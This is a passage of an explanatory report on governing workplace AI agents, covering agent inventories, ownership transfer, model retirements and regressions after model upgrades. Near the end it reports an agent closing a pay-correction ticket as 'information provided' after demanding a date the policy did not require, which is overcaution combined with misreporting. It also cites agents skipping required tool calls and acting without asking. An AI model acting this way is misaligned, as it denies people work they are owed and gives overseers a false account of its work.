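The easiest place to start is the administrator list. For Copilot Studio, Microsoft's *Get informed* describes an inventory of all the company's agents that shows whether each one is published, how users sign in to it and how much they use it. This inventory won't include agents that employees built in ChatGPT. Token Security's *Hidden Custom GPT Security Risks & How to Find Them* offers a tool that lists custom versions of ChatGPT with their owners and access.

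Logs cover more systems but don't always show who did what. Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization* explains how to filter sign-ins to show only those by agents. The invoice agent would not appear, because it signs in as the accountant. The purchasing system's log would show her opening orders at three in the morning, and such odd hours are a useful clue that an agent is at work. Token Security reports that agents running on employees' own computers are also logged as the employee in every system. These made up 68.6% of the agents it found at its customers. Many are programmers' coding assistants, but the firm says other staff have begun to use them too.

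Connector grants show what employees have allowed applications to do, such as read their mailboxes. They are useful for finding unapproved products. But a grant usually applies to the product, not the individual agent, so one grant to ChatGPT may cover a single agent or a dozen.

Comparing two searches can give a rough estimate of how many agents both missed. Suppose the administrator lists show 60 agents and the connector grants lead to 50, of which 30 are also on the lists. The lists then include 60% of the agents found through connector grants. If they include the same share of all agents, the total is about 100. The two searches found 80 different agents, so about 20 are still missing. This method assumes that agents missing from one search are no more likely to be missing from the other. An agent on a free account that works from uploaded files appears in neither, so the true total is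 probably higher than 100.

It also helps to ask, as HUD's auditors did. A manager can ask each team once a year what it has automated, and ask each departing employee which agents will keep running after they go.

### How many agents are unregistered, unused or orphaned

The largest count comes from Microsoft (2026), which reported on its July earnings call that nearly 40 million agents were registered in Agent 365, its product for managing agents, two months after launch and across "tens of thousands of companies". If that means 20,000 companies, the average is about 2,000 agents each. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Azure Tops $100 Billion As Microsoft Reports FY26 Q4 Results* (2026) raises the question of how many of them do useful work. A large number may simply reflect how easy agents are to create.

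The most direct figures on unused agents come from Token Security, which sells tools for finding and restricting agents. It reports that 65.4% of custom chatbots with access to company systems, such as Copilot agents and custom versions of ChatGPT, had never been used, though their access remained active. Everyone in the organisation could open 28.8% of them. Token Security's customers may not be typical, and it doesn't publish how many customers or agents the percentages cover. An unused agent produces no wrong answers, so the main risk is that someone finds it and uses its access.

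Token Security also paid for a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, and helped write the questions. The survey collected online responses from 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026. In the previous year, 82% had discovered agents they hadn't known about, and 41% had done so more than once. 68% were highly confident that they could see their agents, so at least half of respondents were confident despite having found unknown agents. The Alliance treats this as a contradiction, and it may be one, but an organisation that searches well will also find more unknown agents than one that never looks. Only 21% of respondents had a formal process for retiring agents.

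Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 750 enterprise leaders commissioned by the data-governance vendor AvePoint, found that 21.1% of their organisations could not account for unapproved agent activity. For AI tools in general, the share that could not tell whether employees used unapproved ones rose from 6.3% in 2025 to 17.6% in 2026. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports a survey of 202 IT and security leaders for the security firm Cequence. Of these leaders, 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% had done the work to ensure it.

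Two widely quoted figures on unapproved AI use should be read with care. Microsoft reports that nearly one in three employees use unapproved agents, but its stated method was a survey of 1,725 data security leaders, not employees. The security firm Reco counted 414 unapproved AI tools per 1,000 employees at small and mid-size companies. *Four in five AI tools lack IT oversight, Reco finds* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Reco's usage data came from 62 large enterprises, so the source of the small-company figure is unclear. A firm of 100 people with 41 tools would match that rate, and a tool may be a browser extension rather than an agent. Reco's finding that IT had approved only 20% of AI tools fits the stated sample better.

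None of these figures measures how many agents are orphaned. A company can count its own by comparing the owners' names with its list of current staff. *AI Agents*, by oshezaf, documents a ready-made query for Microsoft's security product Sentinel that lists agents whose owners have left or no longer have a working account.

### Microsoft's inventory and ownership controls

Microsoft advises Copilot Studio customers to match the amount of control to the risk. Its *Implement a zoned governance strategy* describes three zones. In the first, anyone can build agents for themselves or their team from content they can already open, and those agents stay private and have read-only access. In the second, IT-approved makers build agents for other departments, and IT reviews the agents before release. In the third, professional developers build the agents that the whole organisation depends on.

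The accountant's agent belongs at least in the second zone because it writes to the payment system, even though she built it for her own work. Many useful agents probably start as private helpers and later gain a connector that takes them out of their original zone. The yearly review is a good time to check for this.

Administrators can block, delete or reassign an agent from a registry in the Microsoft 365 admin centre. According to Microsoft, they can reassign only agents made with Copilot Studio or its simpler tool, Agent Builder. The new owner can edit and delete the agent and gets every file the old owner uploaded, so reassigning an HR manager's agent could also hand over salary data. Microsoft does not list logins stored in connectors among the changes, so the new owner should check those separately. Pentyala (2026) describes a rule for Agent Builder that finds all ownerless agents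 and reassigns them in bulk to the former owners' managers.

Copilot Studio also gives new agents an identity in Entra, Microsoft's directory of accounts. Every new identity must have a "sponsor", who answers for the agent's purpose and decides whether to keep it. By default, this is usually the maker. An identity can also have an "owner", who looks after technical settings. The owner in the register above is closer to Microsoft's sponsor than to its owner.

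The Entra identity also shows what the agent can reach. As Microsoft's *App registration, agent identities, and authentication for Copilot Studio* explains, publishing an agent attaches a list of the agent's connectors to the identity. The agent may perform every operation a connector offers if the maker added the whole connector, but only the actions she chose if she added them individually. The accountant could therefore stop the agent from sending email through the mailbox connector by removing the connector, adding back only the action that reads messages, and publishing the agent again.

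This view has several gaps. Agent Builder agents have no Entra identity. Custom connectors, which a firm with an unusual purchasing system may well need, do not appear in the list of permissions. Older Copilot Studio agents also lack the new identity. Microsoft promises to move them to it automatically in the future, but in a separate guide it tells customers to build a new agent by hand and retire the old one.

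Microsoft also gives conflicting accounts of what happens when a sponsor leaves. In one place it says Entra automatically passes sponsorship to the sponsor's manager. In another, it describes the transfer as a task that an administrator must add to the company's workflow for leavers. The software consultancy Simform concludes that only the workflow is reliable, and that it works only if the directory names the leaver's manager. In its deployment guidance, Microsoft gives a third version, in which the transfer happens without the workflow but nobody tells the manager. An administrator can check what happens at their own company by creating a test agent, disabling its sponsor's account and seeing who is then listed as sponsor.

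A manager who doesn't know they have inherited an agent owns it only on paper. Newer controls may help. In August 2026 Entra Diff, a site that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, listed new policies that can require a minimum number of sponsors and make them reconfirm periodically that an agent is still needed. For the invoice agent, the accountant and her deputy could both be sponsors, and their reconfirmation could be due on the same day as the review in the register.

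## How the model beneath an agent is replaced or withdrawn

The accountant's register entry lists the invoice agent's model as "Model A", version of 12 August 2026. Five kinds of change by other people can make that entry wrong. She may hear about one change six months ahead and never hear about another. Some changes stop the agent, while others leave it running on a different model.

Each time the agent has to decide something, the platform sends the model's provider a request that includes a model name. Some names, such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, refer to a snapshot, a dated version that the provider keeps fixed. Others are aliases, which the provider can point to a newer version without any change to the request.

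| What happens | Who hears about it | Usual warning | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider retires a snapshot | Whoever holds the account with the provider | Two to six months | It stops, unless the platform substitutes another model |
| The provider points an alias to a newer version | People who follow the provider's documentation | No promised period | It carries on with a different model |
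| The platform moves agents to a new model | Administrators, and sometimes makers | A few days to a month, or none | It carries on with a different model |
| The platform's maker closes a feature | Customers and administrators | Three months to a year | It usually stops, and its instructions may disappear |
| The provider changes how it runs the model | Usually nobody until later | None | It carries on, possibly with worse results |

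### When a provider retires a snapshot

Anthropic publishes the retirement dates for its Claude models in *Model deprecations*. The lifetimes below use the dates listed there as of December 2026. They start from the date in each model's name, which can be a few weeks before its release.

| Model | Retirement | Lifetime | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 20 April 2026 | 25 months | 60 days |
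| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 19 February 2026 | 16 months | 62 days |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19 February 2026 | 12 months | 114 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | 15 June 2026 | 13 months | 62 days |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months | 61 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months | 61 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22 January 2027 (planned) | Nearly 15 months | 60 days |

A company that builds on a new Claude model should expect to replace it after a little over a year, with about two months to do so. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and has recently given little more than that. It also lists a tentative earliest retirement date for each active model. Haiku 4.5 passed that date on 15 October 2026 and is still active, so its users could receive their 60 days' notice at any time.

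After the retirement date, requests for the model return an error. Anthropic emails customers who use the model through its own API, but this doesn't include an employee who built an agent on another company's platform. Companies that use Claude through a cloud service have to look up the retirement dates that apply to them, because Amazon Bedrock and one of Google's two Claude services set separate schedules. An IT department with its own Anthropic account can export its usage by key and model to help find agents that still call an old model.

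OpenAI promises more notice, with a minimum of six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, though preview models may get only two weeks. GPT-5 received exactly six months' notice before its API retirement on 11 December 2026, about 16 months after its snapshot date. But on 14 October 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4.1 and two GPT-4o snapshots would stop on 14 January 2027, only three months later. The policy allows faster retirements for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI's schedule lists no such reason here, and these appear to be generally available models. Planning around the full six months would therefore be risky. OpenAI also includes shutdown dates in its machine-readable model list, so an IT department could check them automatically each week.

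Moving to the recommended replacement can also cause an error. Many workflows send settings along with the text. One of the most common is temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. People often set it to zero for jobs like reading invoices, to make the answers more consistent. Anthropic removed temperature and two related settings, `top_p` and `top_k`, from the API version dated 21 October 2026, and a request under that version fails if it includes any of them. Under earlier API versions, models from Claude 4.7 onwards already rejected any non-default value for these settings.

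If somebody had moved an agent from Opus 4.1 to the recommended Opus 4.8 shortly before the August deadline and left its temperature set to zero, its next run would have failed. Deleting the setting fixes the error but also removes the control that the maker wanted. Anthropic recommends guiding the model through its instructions instead.

### When an alias points to a newer version

When an alias is moved to a different model, the platform keeps sending the same model name and gets no error. Anthropic's and OpenAI's notice periods cover retirements, so an owner may learn of the change only from the documentation or from a difference in the agent's work.

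An agent that uses an alias can change silently for a year and still fail when the provider retires the alias. OpenAI lists the undated alias `gpt-5` beside the dated snapshot, and both stop on 11 December 2026. Names that end in "latest" can also be retired. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, `chatgpt-4o-latest` shut down in February 2026 after three months' notice.

A name alone doesn't always show which kind it is. Anthropic's newer models, such as `claude-opus-5-5`, have no date in their names, yet each has its own retirement date, so a missing date does not prove that the name will later point to a different model. A register entry is more useful if it records the exact name in the request and how the provider's documentation describes it.

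### When the platform changes the model by itself

Many employees never see a snapshot's name, because the platform chooses the model or offers a short menu. In Copilot Studio, makers can pick a model or leave the default. Microsoft periodically replaces the default with a newer model, and every agent using the default switches to the new one. Agents also switch to the default if their chosen model becomes unavailable.

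In the last week of October 2025, Microsoft replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as the default outside its US government cloud. Microsoft let makers keep GPT-4o for another 30 days through a setting called "Continue using retired models". During that time, a maker with the setting on could switch between the two models. The preference also applies to later upgrades, so turning it on in advance is worthwhile because the accountant could then run the same invoices through both models and compare the drafts.

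A platform can also retire a model soon after releasing it. Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Studio* dates the general availability of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to March 2026, meaning that Microsoft then considered it ready for production use there. Microsoft later scheduled the model's retirement from Copilot Studio for 30 May. According to itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, which reproduces the retirement notice, makers had a month from 30 April to test other models before an automatic move to Sonnet 4.6. Administrators could postpone the move once, to 30 June.

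Sonnet 4.5 was therefore a production model in Copilot Studio for at most three months. Microsoft withdrew it six months before Anthropic did, so an owner who had checked only Anthropic's dates would not have expected the withdrawal so soon.

A firm's own administrator can cause the same kind of switch. When Microsoft first offered Claude in Copilot Studio, it said that if an administrator disabled Anthropic's models, agents built on them would move automatically to OpenAI's GPT-4o, the default at the time. An administrator might block a supplier over a data-protection question without realising that an agent that handles invoices will start using another company's model to process them.

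Owners have less control over Microsoft 365's declarative agents, including those made with Agent Builder. These agents consist of instructions, files and connectors, and run on the model behind Microsoft 365 Copilot. On 10 December 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that all of them would move to GPT-5.1 from the middle of that month, which left only days to prepare. It later postponed the move to the second half of January 2026. In the updated notice, preserved in itelio's *(Updated) Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Microsoft told administrators that no action was required.

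The move to GPT-5.2 followed in March. Tophhie Cloud Blog's *Copilot extensibility* (2026) reproduces a notice, dated 14 March, of a change that was due to begin around the middle of the month. Varshney's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Declarative Agents Are Getting Smarter with GPT‑5.2* (2026), posted on Microsoft's blog on 24 March, advised makers to check their five to ten most important prompts. Microsoft expected at that point to finish the rollout within a week. Because the change reached users gradually, two colleagues could have opened the same agent on the same day and got different models, so a test by one would not have shown what the other was getting.

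Microsoft has also advised customers against repeating their risk assessment each time the model changes. tannerbriggs (2025), in *Understanding foundation model changes in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, argued that an update leaves data handling, security settings and compliance controls unchanged. This argument is sensible for data protection, but an agent can keep all its settings and still do its job differently. Microsoft's own *Understand model changes in GPT 5.1+* warns that the newer model may reorder, merge or add steps.

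The assurance about data lasted less than a year. In August 2025 tannerbriggs wrote that Microsoft hosted the OpenAI models itself, that OpenAI was not a subprocessor (an outside company that handles customers' data on Microsoft's behalf), and that this held "across all model transitions". On 9 July 2026 Microsoft announced that models operated by OpenAI, including GPT-5.6, would become available in Microsoft 365 Copilot with OpenAI as a subprocessor. They were off at first, but Microsoft's *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* (2026) set 24 July as the date they would switch on unless an administrator opted out. A firm that had stopped reviewing model changes on Microsoft's advice had 15 days to notice that this change made OpenAI a subprocessor.

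Likewise, when OpenAI removes a model from ChatGPT, it moves custom versions of ChatGPT (custom GPTs) to a similar current model. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on 13 February. Business customers could keep using GPT-4o in custom GPTs until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

The same model can remain available far longer in the API than in ChatGPT. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, about four months after the model's snapshot date of 13 November 2025. Programmers can use it through the API until 1 April 2027.

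Some platforms tell customers about a model change only after making it. Moveworks' *Model Update* (2026), dated 17 April, told users of the company's agent-building tool that their GPT-4o actions had already been moved to GPT-4.1. It gave OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o as the reason, although OpenAI's API schedule keeps two GPT-4o snapshots until January 2027. Moveworks may have been following another host's retirement dates. OpenAI plans to retire GPT-4.1 on the same day in January, so those agents may have to be moved again after only nine months.

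Blip, which runs a no-code platform for customer-service agents, asked owners to choose a replacement for GPT-4.1 by 14 October and planned to reroute the agents of anyone who had not chosen to another model. This gives owners time to test and keeps agents running even if their owners don't choose, but an owner who misses the message ends up with a model that nobody has tried on the task.

### When the platform's maker closes a feature

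OpenAI closed or scheduled the closure of several products for building agents in the second half of 2026.

| Product | Announced | Closing date | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistants API, which stored an assistant's instructions and settings on OpenAI's servers | August 2025 | 26 August 2026 | Two newer APIs |
| Agent Builder (unrelated to Microsoft's tool of the same name) | 3 June 2026 | 30 November 2026 | A toolkit for programmers, or ChatGPT workspace agents |
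| Reusable prompts, stored on OpenAI's servers | 3 June 2026 | 30 November 2026 | The customer's own code |
| Evals, for storing test cases and scoring models on them | 3 June 2026 | 30 November 2026, read-only from 31 October | Promptfoo, a separate testing tool |
| Custom GPTs | 11 September 2026 | 11 December 2026 for most Enterprise workspaces | Plugins |

The Assistants API had the longest notice, a year, but some users were still unprepared when it closed. The day after the closure, a user started the forum thread *Recovering an Assistant's instructions after the Assistants API shutdown* (2026) because their help bot had stopped working. Someone who had since left the organisation had typed the bot's instructions into OpenAI's website years earlier, and nobody had kept a copy. The bot's reference documents were still there, but every attempt to read the instructions returned an error.

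OpenAI's documentation chatbot told the user that old assistants were still readable and suggested turning each into a reusable prompt, but neither was possible any longer. Anyone who had converted their assistants in time would have had to move again within months, because OpenAI had already scheduled the shutdown of reusable prompts.

Other people on the thread were in the same position. One had known about the closure but not that their product used the API, and found the instructions in logs the product had sent to a monitoring service. Another recovered theirs from old responses, but a third tried this and failed. One participant complained that OpenAI's emails had announced the end of the API and linked to a migration guide, but never said that OpenAI would delete customers' content.

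A participant also suggested that OpenAI could have blocked the API a week early while keeping the data, since users of the participant's product had complained within hours. A firm can do the same by switching off an affected agent for a day well before the deadline. It will then find out who depends on the agent while the instructions can still be copied.

Keeping a copy takes only a few minutes. The University of Illinois' *Illinois ChatGPT EDU Setup* has staff who are moving custom GPTs between accounts copy the name, description and instructions into a document, and note the conversation starters, uploaded files, recommended model, capabilities and actions. The same list would have saved the help bot, and it could be attached to a register entry.

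The firm needs its own copy of the test cases as well. Customers who used both Agent Builder and Evals were due to lose both products on the same day, just when they would need their old test cases to check whether the replacement agent worked. A test set kept in the firm's own files would still be available after either product closed.

The end of custom GPTs probably affects the most employees, because people without programming skills could build them. OpenAI gave three months' notice. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*, most Enterprise workspaces (the accounts of large companies) could no longer create new ones from 26 October. Existing custom GPTs keep working until 11 December. OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces* gives a later date, 11 February 2027, for workspaces with an approved deferral and for those under FedRAMP, the US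 government's security programme for cloud services. The closure applies to all ChatGPT plans, but the dates for other customers are in their own notices.

A custom GPT's creator or an administrator can migrate it to a plugin, which combines instructions, reference files and connected apps. If the creator has left and the firm removed their account in the normal way, ownership has already passed to a workspace owner, who can migrate the GPT but may not know what a correct answer from it looks like. Pickaxe, a competitor of OpenAI, reports that custom actions, which are maker-defined links to outside systems, must be rebuilt separately. If that is right, the custom GPTs that do the most in company systems will take the most work to move.

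The closure conveniently clears out the many custom GPTs that nobody uses. But it doesn't cancel the access keys that makers pasted into them, so somebody still has to revoke those.

Some closures don't affect existing agents. On 30 June 2026 Microsoft stopped letting people create classic Copilot Studio agents from inside Teams, its workplace chat application, but agents already made there kept working. Microsoft had announced the change six weeks earlier in *Classic agent creation moves from Teams to web experience* (2026).

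### When the provider runs the same model differently

A model is a very large file of numbers that the provider runs on thousands of servers with a lot of software. Faults or changes in the servers or software can lower the quality of the answers while the model's name and snapshot date stay the same. In September 2025, Anthropic attributed weeks of complaints about Claude to three separate faults of this kind, which InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises.

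The longest-lasting fault sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for a different context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). It began on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8% of the model's requests, but this rose to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains that the routing was "sticky", so a user who had reached a wrong server tended to reach it again and could have repeated problems while a colleague noticed none.

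The second fault was a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It put odd characters and broken code into some answers from Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 in late August and early September.

The third fault was in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip. A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, choosing from the most probable candidates. The compiler fault affected the step that finds those candidates, so the model sometimes chose a worse one. The fault affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

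Customers heard about the faults late. Anthropic's public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company opened an incident in early September, about four weeks after the first fault began. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's explanation that its tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read.

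The accountant would have had little chance of noticing. At 0.8%, about three of her 400 invoices a week would have gone to a wrong server. Even if the model had then misread all three, her weekly errors would have risen from 20 to 23, which is well within normal variation.

Quality fell again in spring 2026, this time because of changes to the products built around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes problems that affected its programming tool, Claude Code, as well as its Agent SDK and Cowork. On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which determines how long the model thinks before it answers, because long waits made the program appear frozen. On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour, so the model seemed forgetful. On 16 April it added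 a hidden instruction to keep answers short, and one test later showed a 3% drop in performance.

Anthropic had reversed all three changes by 20 April. It had told users about the lower reasoning effort through a message in the product, but most kept the new default. As in 2025, its internal tests did not reproduce the problems at first, and user complaints led it to the causes.

Customers who called the same models through the API during those weeks were unaffected. Anthropic says it never lowers quality to cope with demand. Its two accounts are detailed enough to be credible, though only Anthropic could check the servers.

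### What a fixed snapshot protects against

A fixed snapshot protects an agent from a moving alias and gives the owner a deadline for replacing it. It also makes other faults easier to find. If the accountant's error rate rises from 5% to 8% while the snapshot stays the same, she can start by checking the supplier spreadsheet and the purchasing system. If the model might have changed too, she has another possible cause that is hard to rule out. Even with a snapshot, she can't completely rule out a fault on the provider's side, because the models in Anthropic's 2025 incident all kept their names while their answers got worse.

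The snapshot keeps only the model constant. The platform's hidden instructions, default settings and method of storing earlier steps can still change, as they did in Claude Code.

Waiting until a snapshot retires also makes the change larger. Anthropic recommends replacing Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 5.5, which skips Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5. An owner who stays on one snapshot for 14 months does one big round of testing instead of two or three smaller ones. That is probably less work overall, but more can go wrong at once, and the owner has to finish any repairs within the two months' notice.

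A fixed snapshot would be worth having for the invoice agent. If the accountant missed the deadline, the agent would stop and the firm could pay suppliers by hand, whereas a silent replacement could draft wrong payments for weeks. A fixed snapshot is less useful for an agent that sends training reminders, because slightly different wording does little harm and a stop could go unnoticed, as with HUD's abandoned robots.

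The accountant may not have that choice, because Copilot Studio lets her pick a model but gives her only 30 days' grace after Microsoft retires it. For declarative agents, Microsoft decides when to change the model. To keep one snapshot for its full life, she would have to ask IT to rebuild the agent so that it calls the provider's API directly. The firm would then hold the account and receive the retirement emails, but she would need a programmer to maintain the agent.

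## What changes in an agent's behaviour when its model changes

After a model change, the accountant's page of instructions goes to a different model, which may format its answers differently, use other tools or apply the 2% rule in a new way. Researchers have measured such changes since 2023, mostly with exam questions, programming tasks and simulated company systems. None of the studies below tested agents that employees had built, so they are a better guide to what can go wrong than to how often it would go wrong with supplier invoices.

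### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) tested OpenAI's March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 on the same tasks with the same settings.

| Task | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones (1,000 numbers) | 84.0% correct | 51.1% correct |
| Writing code that runs as delivered (50 problems) | 52% | 10% |
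| Answering questions that need several look-ups (7,405 questions) | 1.2% exactly right | 37.8% exactly right |
| Giving an opinion in a survey (1,506 questions) | 97.6% answered | 22.1% answered |
| Answering sensitive or dangerous questions directly (100 questions) | 21% answered | 5% answered |

The prompt for the prime number questions included an instruction to think step by step. The March snapshot did so, and its answers averaged 638 characters. The June snapshot usually skipped the steps and answered in a single word. Over the same three months, this model's accuracy fell, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

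The code results are more relevant to agents. The June snapshot put formatting marks around its code that make it look tidy on a web page but stop it from running, so software that ran its answers directly would have failed nine times out of ten. But when Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, 70% of the June programs passed their tests, against 52% in March.

Many people took the study as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the first version of the study had tested only prime numbers. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March snapshot nearly always answered "prime" and the June snapshot nearly always answered "composite". Both snapshots were guessing, and the March snapshot scored higher in the first version because the correct answer was always "prime".

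Chen and colleagues then revised their test to include equal numbers of primes and composites. The March snapshot still did much better on this version, which is the one in the table. Narayanan and Kapoor's result probably differs because they left out composite numbers with small factors. The revised test included many numbers as easy as 16,450, which the March snapshot could classify as composite because it is even.

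Narayanan and Kapoor's broader point holds up better than their explanation of the prime numbers. A model gets its abilities from a long and expensive first stage of training, which the provider doesn't repeat. Providers often redo the cheaper later training, which shapes how the model responds to a given prompt. An update can therefore change a model's behaviour a great deal without removing any ability. Zou, who co-wrote the study, was also cautious, saying in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was "very difficult to say, in general" whether the models were improving.

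For the accountant, a changed behaviour is as disruptive as a lost ability, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, because her agent stops working either way. But if only the behaviour has changed and the new model can still do the task, she may be able to repair the agent just by rewording its instructions.

### How an average can rise while particular cases break

Newer models are usually better, so an owner who avoided every upgrade would miss improvements. The AI evaluation company Toloka has compared models on 711 simulated office tasks. Its *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* reports that, of eleven upgrades from seven vendors, all but the one to GPT-5.6 raised the score. OpenAI's guide for startups reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of that model, did better on one agent test at low reasoning effort than GPT-5.5 did at high effort.

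But an agent can do better on average after a change and still have many regressions, which are cases it used to handle correctly and now gets wrong. Suppose the accountant's agent makes 20 errors a week, and a new model fixes 14 of them but gets six invoices wrong that the old model handled well. Errors fall from 20 to 12, or from 5% to 3%. The six new errors may all be on invoices from one supplier, which the reviewer no longer checks closely because they had never caused trouble.

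Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured how common this is. They asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each of 900 public test questions 50 times, because a model can get the same question right once and wrong the next time. They counted performance on a question as reliably better or worse only if the success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was unlikely to be due to chance.

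| Upgrade | Test | Change in average score (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Specialist knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Hard mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Specialist knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Hard mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
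| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Every row contains both improvements and declines. After the move to GPT-5.5, results were reliably better on 34 of the 300 instruction-following prompts and reliably worse on 25, yet the average rose by less than two points. When Xu and Wu randomly shuffled the model labels 1,000 times, their method found no reliable changes, so noise doesn't explain the results.

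The tests were chosen to be neither very easy nor very hard for the models, so routine work would probably show fewer changes. But an agent that gets 95% of its 400 weekly invoices right has 380 results that could get worse and only 20 that could improve.

Toloka's tasks are closer to office work. An agent had to look up records, read the company's policy, and leave a database in exactly the right state. Toloka ran each task five times and compared the models at the same reasoning effort. At medium effort, GPT-5.5 succeeded 65.7% of the time, compared with 62.0% for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and 57.0% for GPT-5.6 Terra, a version meant for everyday work. The previous upgrade, from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, had raised the score on these tasks by three points. Sol still beat GPT-5.5 on seven of the eight public agent tests that Toloka checked.

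Toloka then looked for tasks that one model got right at least four times in five and the other at most once. Across its four comparisons, GPT-5.6 was the worse model in 123 of these cases and the better one in 30. Toloka publishes its own ranking of models, so it has an interest in showing that other rankings are not enough. It tested GPT-5.5 in April and May and GPT-5.6 in July, and says it cannot rule out that OpenAI changed something else in between. Still, its method is unusually well documented, and the decline persisted when it removed any one type of business or every task whose grading looked doubtful.

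### Six ways the invoice agent could change

The failures in these studies and in users' reports fall into six groups.

| What changes | Example in the invoice agent | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Output format | It writes an amount as "1.250,00" instead of "1250.00" | The payment system may reject the draft, or read the amount as 1.25 |
| Tool choice and arguments (the values it passes to a tool) | It takes the price from the supplier's email and never opens the purchase order | Probably nobody, since the draft looks complete |
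| Refusals | It declines to process an invoice for sodium cyanide, which some metal platers use | The supplier, when the payment is late |
| Literal or loose reading of instructions | It stops flagging differences above 2% when the invoice is lower than the order | Nobody, unless someone counts the flags |
| Length and cost | It adds three paragraphs of explanation to each draft | Whoever pays the bill, and a reviewer who starts to skim |
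| Willingness to act without asking | It drafts a second payment when a supplier sends a reminder | A careful reviewer |

Changes in format are among the easiest to measure. Xu and Wu scored the instruction-following test twice, once strictly and once with allowance for small differences in layout. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 under strict scoring, but only 0.04 points lower with the allowance. A program that needs an exact layout would therefore have failed more often, even though a person reading the answers would hardly have noticed a decline.

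Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, saw similar problems when they gave 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models. Opus 4.5 wrapped some of its data in an unrequested extra layer, and Sonnet 4 once wrote JavaScript instead of Python. They ran each prompt only three to five times and generated the responses by hand, so the study doesn't establish how often such problems occur.

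A wrong format often causes an error message, but the software around the model can hide it. *When the Model Retires* (2026) looks at how open-source projects replaced their AI models. In 14 of 180 confirmed replacements (8%), the program had caught the error from a retired model and shown something harmless-looking instead, such as an apology, an empty result or, in one program for identifying breeds, the answer "Golden Retriever" every time.

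A skipped tool call is harder to notice than bad formatting, because the model can still produce an answer. In the forum post *Custom GPT Actions not triggered on GPT-5.5 Instant*, a user describes a custom GPT that was supposed to fetch data before discussing any share or bond. GPT-5.3 Instant fetched the data, but GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant did not, even though the user had written "ALWAYS call this action" in the description. This is one user's report, and the cause could be ChatGPT rather than the models.

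A model can also pick the right tool and give it the wrong value. In one of Toloka's travel tasks, a customer had paid $697, including a non-refundable $35 fee. GPT-5.6 correctly calculated a refund of $662 but then refunded $697. Wrong values accounted for 30 or 31 of the 123 cases in which it did worse, depending on which of two review rounds is used.

With GPT-5.6, the share of Toloka's runs with a tool error also fell, from 21% to between 7% and 10%, almost entirely because the new model stopped sending badly formed requests in the airline tasks. An owner who judged the upgrade by counting error messages would have called it a success, although the agent completed fewer tasks correctly.

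Changes in refusals can be good or bad. In 2023, an update made GPT-4 less willing to answer dangerous questions, which was presumably what OpenAI wanted, but it also made the model useless for filling in opinion surveys. When Chishti and colleagues asked models for structured data but left out some of the data, Haiku 3.5 produced a record anyway, while Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 returned an empty one. If an invoice had no bank account number, an empty draft would be much safer than one with an invented number.

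A refusal can also look like careful work. In one of Toloka's warehouse tasks, an employee reported missing pay but couldn't remember the date of the shift. The company's policy didn't require one, and GPT-5.5 submitted the correction. GPT-5.6 asked for the date, then closed the ticket as "information provided" without submitting anything.

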